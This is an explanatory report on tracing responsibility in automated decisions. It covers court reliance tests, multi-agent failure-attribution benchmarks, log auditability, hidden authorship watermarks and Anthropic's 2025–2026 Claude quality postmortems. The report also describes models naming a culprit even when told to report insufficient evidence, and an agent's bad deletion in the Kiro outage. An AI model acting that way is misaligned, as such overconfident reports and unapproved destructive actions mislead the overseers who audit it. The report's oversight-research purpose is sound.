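Workday's main argument in November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), was about tracing. Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored the great majority of the people who joined the case. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

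Comparing employers that had the feature with employers that didn't is a poor change test here, because most job applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, and the people describing these results joined the case because employers had turned them down. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications advanced, both at employers with the feature and at employers without it. Workday says the data the parties have obtained contain no ages, so nobody can make that comparison yet for the age claim. The figures do support the narrower point that rejections by an employer that never enabled any of the features are not evidence about those features.

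### Showing reliance from records

The Court of Justice was able to take the words "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court. Other claimants will have to prove something similar, and the obvious evidence is the override rate, the share of cases in which a person departs from what the score suggests. A low rate could mean that staff follow the score, or that staff and the scoring program reach the same conclusion from the same facts.

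Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, so both have an override rate of 5%. Their loan officers then judge comparable files with the score hidden. At the first bank they refuse 90 of 100, so the score changes about 5 outcomes. At the second they refuse 40, so it changes about 55. It isn't clear whether the first bank "draws strongly" on the score. The Court wrote that a low score *leads* to refusal, which sounds causal, but it did not have to distinguish between the two situations.

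Thresholds are better evidence. If a bank's software refuses everyone below 500, that rule shows that the bank relies on the score, without any need for statistics. An unwritten threshold can also show up in the records. Applicants who score 498 and 502 are otherwise much alike, so if the approval rate jumps from 10% to 85% at around 500, the score probably accounts for most of the jump. To check for a jump, an investigator needs each applicant's exact score, the decision, and the dates of any changes to the cut-off. This method provides little evidence about applicants far from the cut-off.

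The time staff spend on review also matters, and the plaintiffs in the Workday case use it as evidence. One rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he had applied. In 2024 Lin found that the number and timing of his rejections, together with allegations about biased training data, made automatic rejection plausible, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that the plaintiffs' 2026 request for a class action describes fast rejections in the evening, overnight and at weekends.

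A rejection that arrives within an hour in the middle of the night is good evidence that nobody read the application, but much weaker evidence about which program rejected it. An employer's fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone who answers "no" to a question about work permits, would result in the same email at the same hour. The record of a rejection therefore has to name the rule or feature that triggered it.

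The plaintiffs' statistics have a similar limit. According to the Duane Morris podcast, the plaintiffs report that rejections of Black applicants differ from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation. But with enough applications, even a small gap can amount to many standard deviations, so the figure does not measure how much the software affected any one applicant.

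Reliance on software is hardest to see when the software ranks people instead of rejecting them. If a recruiter receives 400 applications in ranked order and carefully reads only the top 50, the log would show long review times and perhaps several overrides, all among those 50. The other 350 applicants would be passed over because of their rank. Only a record of the order on the screen and the files the recruiter opened would show this.

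Usually no single company has all of this. SCHUFA had the scores and the lender had the refusals, and the parties in the Workday case need data from hundreds of employers. Missing records therefore hurt whoever has the burden of proof. Lin has placed that burden on the plaintiffs, who must show at the final certification stage that Workday's AI features did not recommend them. If an employer has deleted the recommendations, its former applicants may be unable to show this.

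### Several small influences

The reliance test works best when one score dominates. Suppose a lender buys four scores, on payment history, job stability, fraud risk and address. Each is worth up to 25 points, and the lender's program refuses anyone with a total below 60. An applicant who gets 10 points from each supplier has 40 and is refused. A full 25 from any one supplier would have raised the total only to 55, so no score alone would have changed the outcome, and the lender does not draw strongly on any of them.

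None of the four suppliers seems to have made a decision in the SCHUFA sense. The lender has, because its program refuses automatically, so it owes the applicant an explanation. But the lender knows only the four numbers and can't explain how any supplier arrived at its 10. The Court wanted to close this gap. If an employee looks at the total and really decides, the refusal is no longer solely automated, and Article 22 may not apply to anyone.

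The Court did not consider this situation because the question from Wiesbaden was about one score. A later court could look at the suppliers together and apply *AUDITA*'s smallest-set rule. Any two suppliers would make up the set, because two full scores would bring the total to 70. But it would be strange to tell two companies that they had jointly made a decision when neither knew the other was involved.

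The AI Act's profiling rule works better for this example. A system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk even if it contributes only a few points. Annex III excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so one of the four would probably be exempt. The rule doesn't help with a chain of tools that do not profile anyone. One might extract figures from documents, another might summarise them, and a third might choose which pages an employee sees first. Each could plausibly count as preparatory, even though together they determine most of what the employee knows about the applicant.

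Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that in Colorado, developers and the companies that use their systems can be liable for unlawful discrimination according to their relative fault. The new law also voids contract terms that would shield a company from liability for its own violations. Dividing fault suits the four-score example better than the SCHUFA test does, because it doesn't require finding a dominant component. Somebody still has to work out each party's share of the fault, and the points are a poor guide. If the address score was discriminatory and the other three were sound, its supplier may have caused all of the discrimination while contributing only a quarter of the points.

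## Two benchmarks for finding the responsible component from full and partial traces

To divide fault among several components, an investigator must first work out which of them went wrong. Two benchmarks measure how well people and language models can do this for systems of AI agents. Each consists of failed runs in which experts marked the component at fault and the step where it went wrong, and a method scores a point whenever its answer matches theirs. Who&When supplies only what the agents wrote. TraceElephant also supplies what each agent read, so it can show how much a partial trace reduces accuracy. The reduction is large, but even with full traces the tested methods usually name the wrong step.

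### The decisive step in Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program called CaptainAgent built 126 of them, each a team of agents for a single question. The other, Magentic-One, was designed by hand and has five agents with fixed jobs, such as browsing the web or reading files. It accounts for 58 of the runs. The questions come from two public test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench, and usually take several steps of searching and reasoning.

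The benchmark uses a counterfactual test to define fault. If agent *i* made a mistake at step *t* of a failed run, the pair (*i*, *t*) is a decisive error when replacing that action with a correct one, and leaving everything before it unchanged, would have made the run succeed. When several mistakes pass this test, the benchmark labels the earliest one.

This is close to the change test in the refund case, but it covers only agents that take a turn. Applied to the refund, it would identify the fallback model, because the page of account notes never takes a turn.

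The definition is also vague about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues describe the later actions as "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This could mean that every later agent also does its job properly, in which case correcting almost any early mistake will rescue the run. It could also mean that the later agents behave as they normally would, in which case they might well fail in some new way. The two readings can identify different steps as responsible. The labels don't show which reading applies, because experts assigned them by reading the logs, not by re-running the system.

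Three experts divided the logs among themselves, and each marked the 15% to 30% of their labels that they felt unsure about. They discussed those until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. An expert had to visit the website to tell whether a browsing agent had overlooked a fact or the site had never contained it. In many runs several agents had made mistakes, and choosing the most serious one was partly a matter of opinion.

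### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways to automate the experts' job with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the all-at-once procedure, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads the log one step at a time, judges whether each step contains a mistake, and stops at the first mistake it finds. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

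The table shows how often the model answered correctly when it was also given the right answer to the original question. Investigators often have similar information. In the refund case, for example, it was clear afterwards which customer should have received the money.

| Procedure | Agent, CaptainAgent runs | Step, CaptainAgent runs | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
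| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log helps the model find the responsible agent, probably because it can compare how all the agents behaved, but it helps little with finding the responsible step. When the model wasn't given the right answer to the task, none of the three procedures found the step in the CaptainAgent runs as often as a random guess would have. Those logs have at most 10 steps, so a random guess is right fairly often.

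In the Magentic-One runs, which have up to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three procedures fell to nearly zero on the longest logs. Step-by-step judging ends at the first false alarm, and a longer log gives more chances for one. Binary search needs about seven decisions to narrow 130 steps to one, so a model that chose the right half nine times in ten would still end on the right step less than half the time.

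Two results are more encouraging. If an answer within five steps of the label counts as correct, the all-at-once procedure succeeds in 43% of the Magentic-One runs, which would at least give an investigator a place to start reading. All three procedures also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the Magentic-One runs. That helps a team decide which agent to repair first, but it wouldn't help a customer whose refund went astray, because that customer's case is a single run.

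### Better scores since 2025

Methods that reorganise the log before judging it now get the best results on the runs scored in 2025. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first works out which steps used information from which earlier steps. It traces the wrong answer back through those links, looks separately for agents stuck in a loop, and picks up to four suspects. The model then assesses whether correcting each suspect would have made the run succeed.

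When it isn't given the right answer, this method finds the responsible step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 50.0% of the CaptainAgent runs. It finds the responsible agent in 74.1% and 66.7%, respectively. CHIEF, an earlier system, does slightly better at finding the agent in the CaptainAgent runs, at 68.8%. Across all 184 failures, the method names the wrong step in more than half.

Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, and got lower step scores with three other models, so a stronger model doesn't explain the improvement. Some of it may come from matching the experts' labelling habits. The method includes fixed rules about which agent to blame, for example whether to choose the one that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. Such rules can raise the score by agreeing with the experts, even where a different answer would be equally defensible.

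A high score can also mean little if the labels follow a pattern. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested rules that pick a step without reading the log. Always picking the first step gives the right answer in 15.9% of the CaptainAgent runs. Always picking the last step gives the right answer in 12% of the Magentic-One runs, which beats all three of the 2025 procedures. Several later systems clearly do better than such rules. The highest published score they list for the CaptainAgent runs is 51.6%, more than three times the first-step rule's score.

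Models trained for the task may do better still. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model that found the responsible agent in 81% of cases and the responsible step in 63% on TracerTraj, a collection of failed runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, found the step in 33% of the same cases. TracerTraj contains different runs from Who&When, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

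A successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, does not rely on expert opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. The labels are more trustworthy, but the failures are less realistic because each comes from a single error planted in an otherwise successful run.

Artificial failures can also be too easy to trace. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because methods already get nearly all of them right, and *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that revealed where the errors had been inserted. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some runs have several acceptable answers even when the errors were planted.

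### What each agent read

Logs like those in Who&When show what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that for at least 21% of the 184 failures, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log.

In the refund case, for example, a log of outputs would contain the fallback model's request to pay the wrong account number, but it wouldn't show whether the model had misread a correct page of account notes or copied the number from an incorrect one. A company would need to fix the model's instructions in the first case and the page in the second.

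Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant from 380 new runs, of which 220 failed. Magentic-One produced 91 of the failures, CaptainAgent 85, and SWE-Agent 44. SWE-Agent is a single agent that fixes software bugs, so the benchmark counts its planning and tool-using parts as separate components. The researchers put a small program between each system and its language model to record every request and reply, which captured exactly what the model saw. Each trace also has metadata about the run, including the agents' instructions, their tools and the system's code.

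Three experts again labelled the runs. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It isn't clear how many runs more than one expert labelled at that stage, since the paper also describes dividing the runs among them. They then agreed unanimously on every case. Each run therefore has one official answer, and a method scores zero for choosing a different step, even one that an expert might have chosen at first.

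Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the trace and measured the effect. The judge, GPT-4o, had the correct answer to the task and could open any step of the trace.

| What the judge could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline result is that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is the relative gain in finding the responsible step, where accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. With full traces, the judge got about 67 of 220 steps right instead of 37, and still got about 153 wrong. For finding the responsible component, the relative gain is 22% and the difference is 12 points.

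The losses from removing inputs and removing metadata overlap because the judge can sometimes use one to infer what the other contains. Removing inputs lowers the step score more than removing metadata does, presumably because inputs show which step was the first to receive good information and pass on bad information.

The experiment removes a whole type of field from every step. Real gaps are more irregular, such as one deleted step or an outside supplier's missing log, so the 13 points don't predict the effect of any particular gap. The tasks are public test questions run on three systems, with no customers or outside companies involved. In a real incident the right outcome may be disputed, and without the right answer the full-trace scores fall to 59% for identifying the component and 26% for identifying the step.

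Early mistakes are the hardest to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the judge found the mistaken step in 8% of cases when it fell in the first third of the run and in 52% when it fell in the last third. Magentic-One's failures are concentrated in the early steps, where its orchestrator plans the work, so the judge did worst on the mistakes this system makes most often. A planning mistake may not have any visible effect until another agent acts on it much later.

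### Blaming the checker

TraceElephant defines fault differently. The decisive step is the earliest one after which every feasible continuation of the run fails. An earlier mistake doesn't count if another component still has the job of catching it.

Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5 and a verifier assigned to check facts approves it at step 7. TraceElephant attributes the failure to the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until step 7. Who&When would probably attribute it to the first agent, because step 5 is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. The two benchmarks can give different answers for the same run, so a method may do well on one and badly on the other even if it reads the logs equally well.

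In the refund, TraceElephant's rule would move the blame from the fallback model to the finance employee who clicked Approve if the employee's job included checking the payee. If the job was only to check the amount, the blame would stay with the model. The run is identical in both cases, so an investigator applying the rule needs a record of who was supposed to check what. In TraceElephant, that record is part of the metadata.

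TraceElephant's rule makes sense if the aim is to find the last chance to prevent harm. Repairing a verifier may also stop many kinds of error, whereas repairing one agent stops only that agent's errors. But the rule is a poor guide to where the error started, and it could make it easy to blame whoever signs off. After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. Under TraceElephant's rule, a reviewer who approved an agent's bad deletion would be the responsible component, and the answer would omit the agent that proposed it. An incident report can avoid this by naming both.

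### Replaying a suspected step

TraceElephant also supplies the systems themselves, so a method can replay part of a failed run. Chen and colleagues had the judge name up to three suspected steps and predict what each would have produced without the mistake. They then replayed the run up to a suspected step, changed the request to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps for signs of improvement.

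Replay raised the step score from 30.3% to 33.3% and the component score only slightly, from 65.9% to 66.7%. The paper calls the step gain a 10% improvement, but that figure is again relative, and the gain amounts to tracing about seven more of the 220 failures to the correct step.

The test also doesn't show whether the whole run would have succeeded, which is the criterion in both benchmarks' definitions. Chen and colleagues limited the replay to three steps because longer replays had too much random variation, and because many failures came from faults in a system's design, so even a good correction might not lead to success. If that is right, some of these runs may have had no single step whose correction would have led to success. The full re-runs described in Causal Agent Replay would better test whether a correction rescues a run, but they would take more computation.

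### Failures without a single decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif checked how often failures in τ-bench contain a decisive step. τ-bench simulates an agent serving airline or shop customers, and the agent's success depends on the final state of a database. They counted an action as decisive if, after it, the correct actions could no longer produce the right database. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained one.

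In the other 530, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. The usual convention labels the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, so a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of these failures. On the failures with a verified step, the rule did little better than chance.

The proportion of failures with a verified decisive step varies a lot. With the same agent, it was 2% for the shop and 36% for the airline. In τ²-bench, a newer version of the test, 87% of a different agent's telecom failures had one. Assuming a single culprit may therefore work well for some systems but be wrong for most failures of others.

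In TRAIL, a set of 143 traces, 81% contained more than one error, and the average was about four per trace. According to *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one recent benchmark accepts several defensible answers for each failure. An investigator also needs to be able to accept more than one answer, or to report that no single step was decisive.

### Which missing fields do the most damage

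Some fields matter much more than others. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) contains 216 artificial failures in which one component picks a valid but wrong reference, such as an alias for another customer's record. The mistake has no visible effect until several steps later, when a tool looks up the reference and updates the wrong record. A verifier then detects the mismatch. The swapped account number in the refund case worked in much the same way.

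Zhu and Pu tested how well five models released by mid-2026 could find the origin of each failure. With full traces, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both found the exact step 97.2% of the time, while Qwen 3.7 Max did so 33.8% of the time. Zhu and Pu then cut the traces down to basic metadata or to the generic fields of common tracing formats. The models still detected failed runs almost perfectly, but none found the origin more than 0.5% of the time. Nearly all of their wrong answers pointed to the step where the wrong record changed, because the damage first became obvious there.

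The most important field was the content of the decision, meaning which reference the component had picked. Without it, every model scored zero, even with the rest of the trace intact. Removing the retrieved documents and the list that linked references to records lowered scores by 19 to 80 points. But four of the five models did as well or better without the tools' inputs and outputs, so longer logs are not always better. *CoLFA* (2026) points out that compressing or filtering traces may remove details that an investigator needs, so a company that shortens its traces has to choose carefully what to remove.

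These failures all follow one template in which the wrong choice is visible in the full trace, so the high scores are weak evidence of how models would do on messier cases. On 218 of TraceElephant's failures, the same five models found the step only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time. With the contents blanked out, they found none. Even the best score, 24.3%, is below GPT-4o's 30%, but the procedures differed, and Zhu and Pu cut each request to 3,000 characters, which makes the traces partial. Nobody has yet shown how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

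A partial trace can also lead a model to confidently blame the wrong component. Zhu and Pu made pairs of failures with different origins and removed fields until the two traces were identical, so no reader could tell which origin was correct. They told the models to report insufficient evidence when this happened. When the identical traces still contained plenty of other detail, Claude Opus 5 named a component in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Asking the models to rule out alternatives first helped Claude and the two GPT models but not DeepSeek or Qwen. An investigator who uses a model to read logs should therefore test it on a few cases where the trace doesn't reveal the origin before trusting its answers.

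### Rules that a log can't settle

Missing fields also affect the simpler question of whether the system followed a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from a user". Checking the log can show that the system complied or that it violated the rule. If the log doesn't contain enough information to tell, the paper calls the result undecidable.

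Nian and colleagues show that a rule is undecidable if a field needed to check it is missing from every relevant record. Suppose the refund company requires a finance employee to approve the payee before any money is sent. To check this, an auditor needs the payee on the payment, the payee on the approval screen, the approver's role and the times of both events. An approval record that contains only "Approved" lacks the payee shown on the screen. Logging a million refunds in the same format doesn't help, because every record lacks that field.

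The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is a little too strict for rules with several parts. If refunds must be under 10,000 dollars *and* have approval, a logged refund of 12,000 dollars breaks the rule whatever the approval record contains. The missing field matters when the rest of the record looks fine, which is when an auditor most wants to confirm that the company complied. An auditor might also find the payee elsewhere, perhaps in a screenshot, but that adds the field back from another source.

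Leaving one field out of a log can make many rules uncheckable. If five of a company's 20 rules depend on the approver's role, none of those five can be checked without it. It therefore makes sense to start from the rules and work out which fields the log needs. This applies only to rules that a program can check. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires judgement, and people may disagree about whether it was broken even when the log is complete.

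### A delegation chain with one link removed

Nian and colleagues also propose attribution completeness, a measure of how well a log preserves responsibility. Each action that matters under the rules has a chain running from whatever performed it back to the person who started the task. Attribution completeness is the share of those actions for which the log preserves the whole chain, so a chain with any gap counts as zero. A second measure, the average depth, gives credit for the links between the action and the first gap.

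Suppose a clerk asks Agent A for a credit check on Harbour Kitchens. Agent A passes the task to Agent B, which queries a credit agency using a third-party skill, an add-on package that an agent can load. The table shows what happens if the log is missing the record of the handover from Agent A to Agent B.

| Action | Full chain | Chain left in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A reads the customer file | Agent A, clerk | Agent A, clerk |
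| Agent B looks up the company number | Agent B, Agent A, clerk | Agent B |
| The skill queries the credit agency | Skill, Agent B, Agent A, clerk | Skill, Agent B |
| Agent A emails the result | Agent A, clerk | Agent A, clerk |

With the handover in the log, completeness is 4 out of 4 and the average depth is 2.75. Without it, completeness drops to 2 out of 4 and the average depth to 1.75. If the log had instead lost the link between Agent B and the skill, only the query would have an incomplete chain, and completeness would be 3 out of 4. A missing record near the start of a chain does more damage because it cuts off every action further down.

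Suppose the skill queried the wrong company because Agent A had passed on the wrong name. The damaged log would show the query starting with Agent B, so an investigator might reasonably blame Agent B. The investigator might infer from the timing that Agent A was involved, but the log would not record that link.

The measure can be calculated only if the tester knows the true chain, which is easy in a staged run but not after a real incident, when the missing link may be what investigators need to find. It also tracks only who delegated to whom, so a page of incorrect account notes would never appear in a chain even if it caused the whole error. For harm that arises from several agents acting together, Nian and colleagues suggest recovering the network of influences between them, which is even harder.

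Recording the whole chain of delegation behind a tool call is difficult in practice. The logging tool Aegis checks and signs each call before it runs, typically adding a delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It records what made the call and in which session, but only part of the chain.

### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes only the final text survives, for example when someone pastes an agent's report into an email. Nian and colleagues describe their technique for this situation, implicit execution tracing, which slightly shifts each agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the key can later scan the text to estimate which agent wrote each passage and find where one agent took over from another.

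In tests with four to six agents, the technique assigned 82% to 87% of the words and word fragments to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the passages well, scoring 0.91 to 0.95 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its accuracy in naming the agent fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%. If those figures are ordinary hit rates, the harder result is not impressive, because a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time.

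The technique only works if the company set it up before the incident, so it is another kind of record, carried inside the text. It recovers the order of passages but not which agents sent messages to each other. It can't restore a field that left no trace in the text, check whether the system followed a rule, or repair an altered log. Nian and colleagues haven't tested it against deliberate attempts to erase the pattern, and no outside group has repeated the results.

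*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides a similar identifier in an agent's choices of what to do next, and can recover it when some steps are missing. But the auditor needs the secret key, a log of the remaining choices, and the probabilities the agent gave to each option.

Even a perfect result would identify only which component wrote the text. If the formatter in the refund case had retyped the account number for the approval screen, the pattern in that text would point to the formatter, even though the number came from the account notes by way of the fallback model.

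## Degraded Claude responses in 2025 and 2026: one model name, changed software around it

The benchmarks treat a model as a single component with a fixed name. In August 2025 some customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a good answer to one request and a poor answer to the next from a model with the same name. Anthropic had changed the software and servers that run the model, but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In spring 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse because Anthropic had changed the orchestrator. In both cases, a log that recorded only the model's name would have shown nothing unusual.

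### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, describes three overlapping faults. In one, Anthropic's routing software began on 5 August to send some ordinary requests for Sonnet 4, a Claude model, to servers that Anthropic was preparing so that the model could read up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Requests sent there got worse answers. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

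Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so someone who asked a question in English might have found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The compiler fault affected how Claude chose tokens on TPUs. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random from the likelier ones. On TPUs, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could produce different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was excluded from the choice. Anthropic had patched one case of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the patch, which had been hiding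 a separate bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

| Fault | Models | Period in 2025 | On Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, which also sell access to Claude |
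|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for both Opus models, until 2 September for Sonnet 4 | None |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August until 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | None |

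Even these dates are slightly uncertain. Anthropic gives both 25 August and 26 August for the change behind the compiler fault, and the routing fix did not reach all of Bedrock until 18 September.

Some users fared much worse than average because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too. If each message had been routed independently, someone who sent ten messages in the worst hour would have had about an 83% chance of at least one going to a wrong server, but on average fewer than two would have. With sticky routing, some people had whole conversations go badly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic gave no figure for how much worse those answers were, so the 16% is the share of requests exposed to the problem,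 not the share that failed.

### Why the causes took weeks to find

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month because it couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. Its quality tests didn't detect the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms differed between platforms, and the reports contradicted each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's routing change, which looked routine.

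Anthropic's privacy controls limited when its engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not sent in as feedback. This protects customers, but it kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce. Anthropic had probably also deleted the inputs and outputs from the first two weeks of the routing fault by the time it published its report, since Ezell and colleagues describe 30-day storage as its default. If so, a customer who had kept complete traces would have had better evidence about those weeks than Anthropic.

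The public explanation also changed during the investigation. In a notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic attributed a 56.5-hour problem with Opus 4.1 to an update to the software that runs the models. A later notice, which Willison (2025) posted on 9 September, listed two resolved bugs, one affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not mention Opus 3 until 12 September. An investigator who checked the notices on 10 September to see whether a known problem explained a bad answer from Opus 3 would have wrongly ruled out that explanation.

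InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes commenters who drew different lessons from the bugs. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the trouble. Mike Hearn pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. A unit test might have caught the compiler fault, but it could easily have missed it, because the fault came and went depending on batch size and even on whether debugging tools were on.

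The same inconsistency makes the replays used in the change test less reliable. Suppose the refund company's fallback model had been Sonnet 4 and it had picked the wrong account on 31 August. An investigator who re-ran the step in October would have reached repaired servers. If the model then chose correctly 100 times out of 100, the investigator might conclude that the error was bad luck, or look for a cause in the account notes. The server that answered on 31 August would pass the change test, but the company's log would have no record of it.

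### Claude Code in 2026

The complaints in 2026 were about Claude Code, and the causes did lie in the orchestrator and its settings. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, the company traced them to three changes that affected Claude Code, its Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents) and Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks:

- **Less reasoning by default.** On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "effort", a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Users had complained about delays so long that the program seemed frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April.
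- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March it shipped a change to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen to do what it was doing. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April in release 2.1.101.
- **A demand for short answers.** On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. The line asked Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Anthropic removed it on 20 April in release 2.1.116.

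Anthropic found no fault in its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights had not changed, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) likewise attributes the problems to the software around the models. Both rely on Anthropic's own account, so neither independently corroborates it. The account does explain some odd details of the complaints. For example, the lost-reasoning bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits faster than they expected.

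The measured effects seem modest. Anthropic's tests had shown medium effort to be slightly less capable on most tasks, and the line about short answers caused a 3% drop in one test. Anthropic published no figure for the lost reasoning, which seems the most serious of the three problems for anyone with a long session.

The table shows the default Claude Code set-up for Opus 4.6 on four dates, assuming an up-to-date release. The model's name is the same throughout.

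| Date in 2026 | Default effort | Lost-reasoning bug | Line about short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | High | No | No |
| 1 April | Medium | Yes, after an hour's break | No |
| 12 April | High | No | No |
| 18 April | High | No | Yes |

The date alone would not distinguish these set-ups. Someone who had not installed release 2.1.101 by 12 April presumably still had the bug, and users could change the effort setting themselves. Anthropic had a similar problem, because many of its staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the lost-reasoning bug hard to reproduce. Finding and confirming its cause took more than a week.

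The record therefore needs to identify the orchestrator's version as well as the model's. As with Kiro, it needs the release and the settings actually in force. It also needs a content hash of the full system prompt, which would change if someone added a single line, and a list of any experiments the provider had switched on for that user. An entry might then read "Opus 4.6, Claude Code 2.1.116, high effort, prompt 7c1e, no experiments". With only the model name, an investigator who compared a bad session from 18 April with a good one from 12 April would find no recorded difference between them.

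The model can matter even when the orchestrator caused the problem. Anthropic added the line about short answers because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write too much, but the line also affected Opus 4.6. Another model might have worked well with the same instruction. The change test should therefore vary the orchestrator and the model separately, and if possible together.

### What a model identifier would have to pin

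The 2025 faults show that a model's name needs more detail behind it as well. Eight details would be enough to describe most of what ran:

| Detail | What it identifies | What a customer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | The newest snapshot of a model, whichever that is | The alias in the customer's own request |
| Snapshot | One released version of the model | The snapshot's name |
| Weights hash | The exact file of weights | Available only for models with public weights |
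| Numerical precision | How finely the servers round their numbers | Stated by some hosts of open models |
| Serving software | The router, compiler, safety filters and code that picks tokens | At most a fingerprint |
| Hardware | The kind of chip | Nothing |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness goes into picking tokens | The customer's own settings, but not every default or penalty the host applies |
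| System prompt | The standing instructions | The customer's own, but not always text that a host adds |

It can be hard to tell an alias from a snapshot by name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates from its snapshot names with the 4.6 models. A log that contains an alias also needs the date of the call, so that someone can look up which snapshot the alias pointed to that day.

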